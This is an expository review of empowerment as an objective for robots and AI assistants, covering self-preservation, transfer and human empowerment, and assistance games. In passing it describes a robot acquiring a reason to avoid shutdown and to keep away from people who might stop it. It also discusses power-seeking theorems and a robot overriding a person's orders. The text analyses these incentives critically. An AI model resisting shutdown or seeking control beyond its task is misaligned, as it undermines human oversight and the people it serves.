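A wrecked robot, like the one at the bottom of the cliff, can no longer influence its sensors, so its empowerment is zero and the engineer doesn't need to add a penalty for crashing. An engineer who trains a robot with rewards instead has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash, and can easily set the penalty too low, or so high that the robot hardly moves.

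The score is the same whatever caused the loss. A robot with a broken axle, a flat battery or someone's thumb on its emergency stop has zero empowerment in each case, although its owner would call the first a disaster and the last routine. (This also gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.)

The loss also affects the robot's choices only if it falls within the horizon. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) found this problem in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, where a computer-controlled character accompanies the player through a dungeon. Characters in such games usually fight at full strength until they lose their last health point, so the companion could not compute any loss from an earlier injury. It therefore defended the player only if its horizon was longer than the number of health points the player had left.

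To fix this, they made a character's actions fail more often as its health declines, which lowers its empowerment. On the open floor of the earlier grid, a robot with five reliable actions has 2.32 bits of empowerment. If every command to move fails half the time and leaves the robot where it is, it has 1.00 bit, and if three quarters fail, it has 0.50. Some physical damage, such as motor wear, also makes actions fail increasingly often. A battery that delivers full power until it is empty causes no failures beforehand, so the robot needs a horizon long enough to include the moment the battery runs out.

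### Balancing without a goal

Most of the evidence that robot empowerment leads to self-preservation comes from the balancing tasks mentioned earlier. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone simulated a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift the pole in one go, so the controller had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. At each step, the controller compared where 125 sequences of three actions would lead. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced.

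They then gave a conventional optimal controller the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible. It moved the pole in nearly the same way as the empowerment controller, although it had calculated the value of every state in advance and the empowerment controller looked only a short way ahead. A weak motor has the most influence when the pole is upright, because a small push can then send it either way.

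Later studies repeated the result with other methods. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) describes a learned policy that reliably swung the pendulum up. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), three versions of empowerment got it upright after about 13, 10 and 10 seconds and then held it there with very little force.

The simulated bicycle is a clearer case of avoiding breakdown. Once it leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, it counts as fallen and stops, and its empowerment is zero because no action changes anything. The controller could lean to either side, turn the handlebars either way or do nothing. Jung, Polani and Stone started the bicycle at angles of up to 10 degrees, sometimes already tipping further, and the controller kept it upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of these starting conditions. In many of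 the failures, no rider could have kept it upright.

The designers contributed more to these results than the phrase "without a goal" suggests. They chose the horizon and the amount of noise by trial and error, separately for each machine. With too little noise, nearly every state scores close to the maximum, and with too much, the controller's actions become indistinguishable. The double pendulum could balance only because the designers gave it an extra action, which a conventional controller computed specifically for the balanced position.

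Jung, Polani and Stone also chose tasks that suit empowerment. The system has to stay "alive", and the state a designer would want is also the state with the most control. This isn't always true for a household robot. If its charging dock is a tight slot, driving in reduces its options now, and a calculation with a short horizon stops before the battery would run flat, so it misses the benefit of charging.

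### A robot that follows a person

Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) tested robot empowerment on a physical two-wheeled robot that follows a human co-worker. A stereo camera tracked the person and a laser scanner detected obstacles. A forward model, learned from 950 recorded data points, predicted how the wheel speeds would change the robot's position and direction.

Before the run, the researchers computed the robot's empowerment at regularly spaced points across the room. If a sequence of commands would have taken the robot into an obstacle, the program left the robot in place, so positions near walls and in corners scored low. During the run, the program raised the scores of positions closer to the person but set those within one metre to zero. The robot then moved step by step to the nearest position with a higher score.

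In the run that Leu and colleagues describe, the robot went around the obstacles, although it could have kept its distance from the person without doing so. The path ended as far from the person as the spot directly behind them, but at a point where the robot had more ways to continue. This is what Salge and Polani mean by giving a robot a reason to choose between actions that do the job equally well. In their account of the experiment, they add that the robot avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person because it would have restricted the robot's movement.

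The experiment shows only that the measure can guide a real machine. Leu and colleagues programmed the person-following behaviour and the one-metre zone by hand, and their model did not predict the person's movements. Their paper mainly presents a software architecture and does not compare the robot with an ordinary path planner that keeps a set distance from walls. For safety, they relied not on empowerment but on a separate circuit that cut power to the wheels if the laser detected an obstacle dangerously close.

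### Keeping away from unpredictable people

If the forward model includes people's movements, a robot that maximises its own empowerment will tend to avoid anyone it can't predict. A person who may step into its path, pick it up or stop it makes the results of its actions less certain, which lowers its empowerment.

Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Its empowerment was zero inside that distance and reduced for some way beyond it, since the person might take a step closer. They then replaced their model of the person with a more accurate one, which predicted movement towards the upper left. The area of low empowerment shifted in that direction and its edges became sharper. The robot could now keep its empowerment high fairly close to the person by staying on the side opposite the predicted movement.

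On the grid, if a person next to the robot on open floor has an even chance of triggering its shutdown, the robot's expected empowerment there is 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.16 bits, less than the 1.58 bits it would have in a corner. The corner remains better whenever the chance of a shutdown is above about 32%. A useful household robot would spend much of its time near people who are at least that hard to predict.

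Salge and Polani point out that a robot's empowerment falls both when a person is erratic and when the robot hasn't learned how that person behaves. A robot could therefore avoid strangers and so never learn to predict them. They suggest that such robots may need something like the socialisation of children and young animals.

Jung, Polani and Stone used a different remedy when their controller had to learn how the pendulum worked. The less certain the controller's prediction for a state, the closer they moved that state's score to the highest possible value, so that the controller would explore it. This is harmless with a pendulum, but near people it would reverse the problem, because the robot would seek out those whose reactions it can predict least well.

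In the dungeon game, Guckelsberger and colleagues found the same avoidance and tried to reduce it. The companion's model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The companion therefore kept out of the player's line of fire, even though the player was its ally.

They added a rule they call trust. After the game program computes the empowerment values, it discards any player action that would, with more than a set probability, reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. It then computes the companion's expected empowerment from the remaining actions. With this rule, the player's line of fire lowered the companion's score less, and the companion was less inclined to flee. The rule doesn't affect enemies, and it applies only when the companion is one move from losing all its empowerment.

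Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They present maps of scores and videos from a few scenarios they designed themselves, with no human players, which show that the mechanism works but not how well people would get on with it. Salge and Polani suggest that a real robot with this assumption could concentrate on actual threats without also guarding against "friendly fire". But people are sometimes careless around robots, and the assumption removes that danger only from the robot's predictions. A better model of what people actually do would be preferable where one is available, and Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest learning how often players take each action.

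People can raise a robot's empowerment as well as lower it. In Jung, Polani and Stone's simulation of a taxi on a grid of 25 cells, empowerment was higher in the cells around a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up gave the taxi another way to change its surroundings. Salge and Polani expect a robot to approach someone who might repair or recharge it, if its model predicts far enough ahead. They think that without such a benefit, a robot guided only by its own empowerment will probably drift away from people over time.

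### Keeping the robot within reach

Transfer empowerment is meant to prevent this drift by keeping the robot where the person can affect it. Salge and Polani call this operational proximity, which need not mean physical closeness. A person may have considerable influence over a robot that can see them from across a large hall, but none over one behind a thin wall. Guckelsberger and colleagues imagine a companion that can't fight but can operate terminals. It might be most useful far from the player, unlocking doors for them.

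In the game by Guckelsberger and colleagues, two rooms are joined by a narrow corridor where a character can't move sideways. When only its own empowerment guided the companion, it stayed in the middle of its room after the player left. They then added transfer empowerment from the companion to the player, which is high where the companion can affect what the player perceives. When this term had a weight of at least 0.3, the companion followed the player through the corridor. In open space, it kept close but tended to stay on cells diagonal to the player, where it was not in the way.

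One of the two ways a person's actions can affect a robot's sensors is through the world alone, as when the person blocks the robot's path or pushes it aside. In the simulation with the safety shutdown, the person could stop the robot by approaching it or let it continue by staying back. This choice slightly raised transfer empowerment in a ring at the shutdown distance.

In the other pathway, the robot perceives what the person does, responds, and then senses the result of its response. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that moves in the same direction as the person whenever it has a clear view of them. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot could see the person and was far enough away to avoid being shut down.

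On a grid, a person who can step in four directions or stand still has 2.32 bits of empowerment over a robot if each action sends it to a different one of five cells. If the person can only stop the robot or let it drive on, their empowerment is at most one bit. It is zero if a wall hides the person from a robot that responds only to what it sees. The person's influence here therefore depends mostly on how the robot reacts, and a designer can increase it by changing the robot's policy.

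The exact response doesn't matter for the score, as long as it is consistent. A robot that always steps left when the person steps right also gives them 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such regularities and use them as simple gestures. Someone who notices that the robot backs away when they step forward can use this to move it out of a doorway. With enough reliable reactions, a person could build a small command language that nobody had programmed.

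This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it. Salge and Polani programmed the mirroring, so the result shows that responsive behaviour scores well, but not that a robot maximising the score would discover it. The simulated person moved at random and learned nothing. The usual open-loop calculation also can't represent how both sides react within the horizon, so Salge and Polani recommend the closed-loop form.

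### Why the influence should run from person to robot

Guckelsberger and colleagues used transfer empowerment in the other direction, from companion to player, and this also kept the two together. Salge and Polani still prefer the human-to-robot direction for robots.

One of their reasons is that the robot can adjust its own reactions to the person but can't directly improve the person's reactions to it. The pathway from human to robot through reactions depends on the robot's policy, while the pathway from robot to human depends on the person. The score for the robot-to-human pathway is highest when the person reacts reliably to whatever the robot does, and people shouldn't have to become more predictable for the robot's benefit.

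Salge and Polani's other reason is that a person and a robot have limited control to share over anything both can affect. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment began to fall in exactly the area where human-to-robot transfer empowerment rose, because as the person gained control over the robot's position, the robot lost it. They conclude that if one agent has full control of a shared variable, the other has none.

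This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose a person and a robot each have a switch that toggles the same lamp. If the robot leaves its switch alone, the person has one bit of control over the lamp, and vice versa. Each can have full potential control, provided the other stays passive and predictable, but they can't both use it at once because the lamp can carry only one bit in total. If the robot flips its switch at random, the person has no control over the lamp.

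The lamp example supports Salge and Polani's practical conclusion. A robot rewarded for its influence over what a person senses may get more reward by making the outcome depend on its own actions, even when the person would like to decide it. Rewarding the robot for the person's influence over it removes this incentive. A robot can also gain options without taking any from people, for example by learning to open a jammed window.

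### What an order adds

Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from obeying verbal orders. An order such as "bring the red cup" specifies a particular outcome. Transfer empowerment measures how many outcomes the person can bring about, so it is the same whether a raised hand makes the robot come, leave or spin around. The person has to discover what each gesture does, and can ask only for things that some gesture happens to produce.

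The measure also counts the person's unintended influence on the robot. The mirroring robot moves whenever the person moves, so someone who crosses the room to open a window also sends the robot across. With a robot that follows orders, the person can choose when to direct it.

A small extension of the grid shows that transfer empowerment can favour the less useful of two robots. Suppose only the positions of the person and the robot matter, and the person can perceive both.

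| Behaviour of the robot | Transfer empowerment, human to robot | Human empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Copies each of the person's five possible moves | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Drives forward if the person raises a hand, otherwise stands still | 1.00 bit | 3.32 bits |

Copying gives the person no new combinations of positions, because the two always move together. With the hand signal, the person can combine any of their five moves with either of the robot's two responses, which makes ten combinations. Transfer empowerment ranks the copying robot first, although most people would probably prefer the one that waits for a signal. Transfer empowerment may still be useful for keeping a robot responsive, but the example is a reason to prioritize human empowerment where the two measures disagree, as Salge and Polani intend.

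### The objection that this builds in power-seeking

Robot empowerment rewards a robot for its own control, which looks like the motive that many researchers fear in advanced AI. They usually worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Power may be another of these things, in which case a machine could seek power over people even though nobody had asked it to.

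In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea mathematically. In their model, an agent moves endlessly through a finite set of states and maximises the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They defined power as the ability to reach valuable states, and proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

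For example, a robot at a junction can turn left into a room it can't leave, or right into a hall where it can choose between two other rooms that it also can't leave. Each of the six ways to rank the three rooms from best to worst is a possible goal, and four of them favour turning right because the best room lies beyond the hall. "Most" in the theorem therefore refers to rearrangements of the rewards, not to the goals that engineers actually give to machines, which may be far from evenly spread across those rearrangements.

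Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

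Each step needs its own support. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people who want some power don't want to rule the world. He concludes that neither Turner's theorem nor the leading informal argument establishes the strongest claim.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea, partly in answer to earlier criticism by Thorstad. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on specific assumptions about goals and environments, but his own model is more general. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and may value the final outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these values at random without favouring any outcome. In this model,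 power is useful for most goals under several definitions of power.

But Tarsney also proves that often neither of two options gives an agent more power in a sense that most goals would favour. Predicting the agent's choice then requires knowing something about its goals. The tendency to seek power allows better predictions when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

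Designers deliberately give an empowerment-maximising robot a motive to gain control, so the debate over whether that motive arises by default is partly irrelevant here. At the junction, four of the six goals lead the robot into the hall. A robot that maximises its own empowerment always goes there, because having two reachable rooms gives it one bit of empowerment, while having only one gives it zero. Empowerment also assigns a number to every state, so it ranks options even where Tarsney shows that no general notion of power can. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore sometimes gain control that its task doesn't require.

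Thorstad's reply to the broader fear doesn't help much here either, because his bank customer holds back due to other values, and a robot guided only by its own empowerment has none. The measure itself doesn't make the robot friendly. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) used the same kind of calculation to create game opponents that act to increase their own empowerment and decrease the player's.

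His point about degree is more useful. A robot that counts only its position a few steps ahead can't score higher by acquiring money or influence, because neither appears in the calculation. For the follower robot, seeking control amounted to keeping away from walls. This protection depends on narrow sensors and a short horizon, and better methods are likely to weaken it. Ji and colleagues' game-playing agent, which counted everything in its inventory, gathered materials and made tools without being told to. That was harmless in a game, but the objection becomes more serious for a robot in a house as designers add to what it senses and extend its horizon.

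Salge and Polani meant robot empowerment to be used alongside other forms of empowerment, and they chose the direction of transfer empowerment partly so that the robot would have no incentive to take control from people. They also conjecture that robot empowerment is only a short-term substitute for human empowerment. A robot that looked far enough ahead might keep itself in working order because a broken robot can't protect or assist anyone. Nobody has shown that self-preservation would emerge this way. If it did, the robot would have a reason to preserve its own control only as long as doing so served the person, a limit that robot empowerment lacks as a goal in its own right.

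## The human's empowerment as the robot's objective

Human empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to that person's own senses. The robot appears in it only as part of the person's surroundings, like a piece of furniture that can move, but it uses the score to choose its own actions. From the current state $s$, it picks the action that it expects to leave the person, not itself, with the most influence:

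$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathfrak{E}^{H}_n(s') \mid s, a_R\right]$$

where $s'$ is a state that could follow the robot's action $a_R$, and $\mathfrak{E}^{H}_n$ is the person's empowerment over $n$ steps. The person may spend the afternoon in an armchair, and the robot will still try to preserve what they could do if they got up.

### The laser simulation

Salge and Polani demonstrate the idea in a simulated room where a laser beam from the right-hand wall stops the person from crossing. The beam doesn't harm the robot, whose body can block it. They placed the person near the beam and computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam near the right-hand wall, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood right next to the person and got in their way. When the robot was too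 far away to affect the person, its position made no difference.

The robot has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross. The grid from the earlier examples shows why. Suppose the beam acts as a wall and the horizon is two steps:

| Position of the person | Beam unblocked | Robot blocks the beam at its source |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the beam | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
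| One cell further back | 12 cells, 3.58 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Two cells further back | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |

The robot's objective increases by 0.5 bits when it helps someone beside the beam, by very little when the person is one cell further back, and not at all when the person is farther away. The robot doesn't need a rule about lasers or information about whether the person wants to cross.

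### Causing harm and allowing it

Asimov's First Law has separate clauses for injuring people and for letting them come to harm. Human empowerment covers both with one number because it depends on the person's situation, regardless of what caused it. A robot or a beam that blocks someone's path reduces the cells the person can reach. The robot treats doing nothing as another action and compares its consequences with those of the others.

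A robot can also interfere by being unpredictable. If it wanders around near a person, the results of the person's own actions become less certain, which lowers their empowerment even if it never touches them. In the dungeon game described earlier, the same measure led the companion to kill enemies that it expected to shoot the player. (The calculation left out the enemies' own empowerment, and it would leave out a human bystander's in the same way.)

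But protecting someone's options is different from protecting the person. Suppose someone stands at the edge of a drop, and a fall would leave them conscious at the bottom but unable to move. As in the earlier cliff example, they have more empowerment at the open edge (2.32 bits over one step) than behind a railing (2.00 bits), so the robot has a reason to take the railing down. It still has that reason if they have a one-in-ten chance of slipping before they can act, because that lowers their empowerment at the open edge only to 2.09 bits.

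A robot that adds up scores over time does better. If the same risk of slipping recurs at each step, the railing has the higher total after only two steps, 4.00 to 3.97, and its lead then grows. Whether the measure captures "do not permit harm to be caused to a human", as Salge and Polani claim, therefore depends on how far ahead the robot counts losses.

### What the robot has to know

To compute human empowerment, the robot has to recognise which objects around it are people. It also needs to know what they can do, what they can perceive, and how their surroundings, including the robot, will respond to their actions. Salge and Polani acknowledge this is difficult but expect rough models of human action and perception to be good enough and to carry over from one setting to another.

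Mistakes in these models change what the robot protects. If the robot assumes a wheelchair user can climb stairs, laying a ramp over them adds nothing to the empowerment score. If it assumes a blind person can see, it may switch on a light and count that as help. The robot can also underestimate someone and clear a path they could have cleared themselves.

### Obedience and welfare

An elderly man wants to change a light bulb and asks his robot for a rickety ladder. An obedient robot would fetch it. A robot that maximises his safety might refuse and keep him in his chair. One that maximises his empowerment would bring the ladder and hold it steady. He would then be able to reach the ceiling or stay on the floor, and the result of climbing would be more certain. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release about the proposal, Salge says people don't want to be "oppressively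 protected by robots".

The robot's objective gives no weight to the man's orders, which can also work against him. If he tells it to throw out half his books, it has a reason to refuse, because he would have fewer options. The score doesn't measure how much he likes his options, either. A choice among 32 meals he dislikes scores five bits, while his favourite meal with no alternative scores zero.

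### Learning what the person wants

A robot could instead work out that the man wants light, and change the bulb itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard model of this approach, the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward at every step:

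$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

The parameter $\theta$ represents what the person wants, and only the person knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Since the robot's reward is the person's reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the person has a reason to teach it. The robot learns to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee.

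Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and then a robot make office supplies. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially considers every division of value between the two equally likely.

Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes the person chose the most valuable option will infer that they probably have a clear preference for paperclips, and will make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 to signal their preferences to the robot, which then produces 3.2 more value for them.

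Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, doing a task as well as possible isn't the best way to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar effect in a simulated kitchen, where only the person knows the recipe. Sometimes the person's best move is to wait, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

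The strongest argument for learning what people want is that a robot that maximises human empowerment ignores what they communicate through their actions and words. In the office example, the person's three choices lead to three different final stocks whatever the robot does, so their empowerment is 1.58 bits whether the robot makes paperclips, staples or nothing, even if they have asked for staples. Making supplies can increase the person's empowerment only if the robot's horizon extends to what the person could do with them.

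The best argument for making human empowerment the robot's objective is that what people want may be impossible to learn. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games require people to have a true set of preferences that the robot can identify. But people's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit many goals. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want coffee, a snack or a break from the conversation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also gives the difficulty of inferring intentions as a reason for training assistants to empower people.

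The objection that people's goals change is strong against the 2016 model, in which $\theta$ stays fixed. A designer can answer part of it, because a fixed $\theta$ can still describe someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, though not someone who decides to give up caffeine. Uncertainty about the person's goals is less of a problem, since the robot can act on its best estimate. It becomes serious when the robot's list of possible goals leaves out the real one.

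The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. Heitzig and Potham suggest a robot that starts by giving equal weight to many possible goals and shifts the weights as it learns about the person. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like a player in an assistance game, and the faster it forgets, the more it goes back to keeping every option open. They don't test this design, but it would let a robot act on a plain request without treating the request as permanent.

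### When people want fewer options

People sometimes choose to have less influence for a while. The following three cases are illustrations derived from the definition, not experiments.

A sleeping person can't act on anything, so their empowerment over the next few minutes is zero. While they are awake, going to sleep is one of their options, so a robot that maximizes their empowerment over a short horizon has a reason to keep the bed clear. But it also has a reason to wake them as soon as they doze off because, as with the cliff, its objective rewards having the option more than using it.

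A longer horizon fixes this if the forward model includes tiredness. Suppose exhaustion makes half of a person's movements fail, which reduces their empowerment on the open grid from 2.32 bits to 1.00. If we add up their empowerment each hour over a day, the total is 24 if they stay awake and 37 if they sleep for eight hours and are rested for the other sixteen. The robot will then let the person sleep, but it will also have a reason to send them to bed when they want to stay up with friends. A model of the person's goals would help it distinguish the nights when they want to sleep from the nights when they want to stay up.

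Anaesthesia before an operation also reduces a patient's empowerment to zero, so a robot that looks only minutes ahead would oppose it. A robot that looks several months ahead would favour it if the operation will restore the use of a leg. Neither robot considers the patient's consent. The second would favour the operation just as much if the patient had refused it, and would oppose a risky cosmetic operation that the patient wanted but that would not let them do anything more.

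Learning the patient's goals helps the robot predict what the patient will agree to, but it doesn't replace consent. A surgeon who is certain that a patient wants an operation still has to ask. Consent gives permission, and a robot needs a separate constraint to respect it.

The hardest case is a smoker who asks the robot in the morning to lock away their cigarettes and keep them locked up that evening, whatever the smoker says later. Locking them away removes an option, so a robot with a short horizon would refuse. A robot with a horizon of decades and a forecast of lung disease would agree, but it would also lock away the cigarettes of smokers who had never asked. Heitzig and Potham expect, but don't prove, that a robot guided by their own measure of human power would behave similarly, giving someone the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't.

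Modeling the smoker's goals doesn't settle which request the robot should follow, because the smoker has one goal in the morning and another in the evening. In an assistance game with a fixed $\theta$, the robot would have to treat one request as a mistake. A robot that quickly updates its beliefs would follow the latest request, which is what the smoker asked it not to do.

The empowerment measure gives no value to locking the cigarette cupboard because it is calculated as if the person could carry out any sequence of actions, including leaving an open packet alone all evening. A lock would add nothing for someone with perfect self-control, but a real smoker might abstain on three evenings out of ten with the cupboard open and on all ten with it locked. If the robot locks it only on request, the smoker can decide each morning whether to smoke that evening. To count this as a gain, the robot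 needs a model of how people fail to do what they intend.

Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximising channel capacity would offer a person as many options as possible, even though people make worse choices when they have too many.

### Moving through a crowd

In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof used human empowerment to train a simulated robot to cross a space with five simulated pedestrians. The robot's reward gave three quarters of its weight to the pedestrians' empowerment over a single step, as estimated by neural networks. The rest went to a conventional reward for reaching the robot's destination, with penalties for collisions and for coming too close to people. Each pedestrian's sensory input was a map of who was nearby and how they were moving.

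The researchers compared this robot with SARL, a leading navigation method that didn't use empowerment, and with a robot that the pedestrians couldn't see and so didn't react to:

| Robot | Robot's travel time | Pedestrians' travel time | Robot's jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.51 m/s³ |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.77 m/s³ |
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.73 m/s³ |

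Pedestrians took 15% less time with the empowerment-trained robot than with SARL, and no longer than when they couldn't see the robot. The robot took only 0.3 seconds longer. Its average separation from people was almost the same as SARL's (0.43 m against 0.41 m), so keeping its distance doesn't explain the pedestrians' shorter times. In one run that van der Heiden and colleagues describe, the empowerment-trained robot waited while people passed, whereas SARL cut in front of two of them and made a third change course.

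Thirty people then each controlled one pedestrian in a simulator and rated how socially the robots behaved. The empowerment-trained robot received the highest scores.

This is reasonable evidence that a robot can learn to give way when its objective includes human empowerment. It is weaker evidence that this objective keeps people safe, because the designers programmed the penalties for collisions and closeness by hand. The simulated pedestrians also followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule, so their behaviour was much easier to learn than a real crowd's.

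### Whether people feel in control

Salge and Polani justify their measure partly by linking it to how people feel. They cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people suffer mentally when the results of their actions seem random or never vary.

In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) had twelve people steer a car along a moving road on a mobile phone, using three commands (left, right and straight on). The researchers added noise and a delay of about a third of a second to lower the drivers' computed empowerment from 1.58 bits to 0.49 and then to 0.06. On average, as empowerment fell, drivers spent more time off the road, felt less certain where the car was and became more frustrated. Nine of the twelve preferred the version with the highest empowerment.

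Any measure that falls as noise and delay increase would have predicted the same order. The drivers had three commands throughout, so the experiment shows that people dislike unreliable controls, but not that they want more options. The version with the lowest empowerment also showed the car's position as a wider cloud of points, which could by itself explain some of the uncertainty.

Other evidence conflicts with this. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer ignored their wrong commands. This weakened the connection between the keys and the dot, but people performed better and felt more in control. If a computer filtered out every wrong command, the dot would head for the square whatever the person pressed, so the person would have no influence over its direction.

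People's sense of control therefore seems to depend on success as well as influence. This favours robots that learn what people want, since they can help people succeed. It also means that a robot could take control away from people without their noticing, so asking people how they feel isn't enough to check whether they still have control. Researchers often do ask, though. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, uses a six-item questionnaire, partly because recent work has cast doubt on indirect measures such as people's estimates of the delay between an action and its effect.

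More recent experiments on assistance have similar aims but don't maximise empowerment. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, 2026) compared methods of helping people steer. Methods that preserved the natural variation in people's movements gave them a better experience, with similar task performance.

*GRACE* (2025) describes a physical robot that hands objects to people with limited movement. The robot predicts how far each person can reach and adapts the handover to that prediction. Users reported using their own abilities more actively, and feeling safer, than with a cautious standard rule. The robot's designers chose this aim themselves, but the result supports Salge and Polani's requirement that a robot model what a person can do. A robot that underestimates someone's reach will do things for them that they could have done themselves.

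## Learning to empower a person from data

Models of what a person can do and perceive are hard to build by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to learn a person's influence by observing the results of their actions. Most of this work uses games and computer code instead of robots.

### Early substitutes for the full calculation

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), added human empowerment to an assistant's other rewards:

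$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}^{H}$$

The weight $c$ sets how much empowerment counts. Du and colleagues wanted the assistant to learn while a real person was using it, but exact empowerment took too long to compute. Their program instead simulated random action sequences from the current state and measured the variance of the end points.

Variance is a crude substitute for empowerment. A person who can reach the positions −1, 0 and 1 on a line has 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the variance of those positions is 0.67. If they lose the middle position, their empowerment drops to 1 bit but the variance rises to 1. Variance also includes the effects of random disturbances, which the person didn't cause. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the noise is weak and the same everywhere.

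They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks. They compared it with goal inference, in which the assistant works out from the person's moves which cell they want to reach. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the results over 100 trials were:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
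|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the real goal | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The simulated person then just waited beside it, so the assistant never learned of its mistake. A real person would probably point or complain, so the simulation likely overstates how often goal inference fails. The slowdown from ignoring the goal is more believable. When goal inference had the right candidates, the person needed almost twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant as with goal inference.

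Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's last 20 commands as input and could override the player. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded for landing at the right site, whose location it wasn't given, and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. The bonus raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, because the copilot learned to steady the craft. Players also rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

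This is good evidence that the bonus helps real people, but both copilots also had a reward for landing. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. Hovering keeps every landing site available, so an assistant rewarded only for keeping options open gains no reward by landing.

AvE also needs a simulator to try random actions in. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. Their helper tries to increase another agent's "choice", which they measured in three ways: the number of states the agent can reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of its state after those steps, and the entropy of its next action.

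In one of their grid worlds, a helper with a long enough horizon stood on a switch that held a door open for the other agent. In another, the apple the agent wanted lay at the closed end of a corridor. Some helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance because the agent would have had fewer choices inside.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used the entropy of an agent's next action to train helpers in two larger games. In a game where two agents had to gather apples together, the helper did almost as well as one that shared the other agent's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the agent's own reward. But the program read the agent's action probabilities directly from its policy, which a robot can't do with a person. The measure also rewards indecision, since someone who hesitates between two doors scores one bit and someone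 who walks straight to the front door scores zero.

### Counting what the person actually does

Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a method for larger worlds in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, the mutual information that the person's actual behaviour produces, added up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

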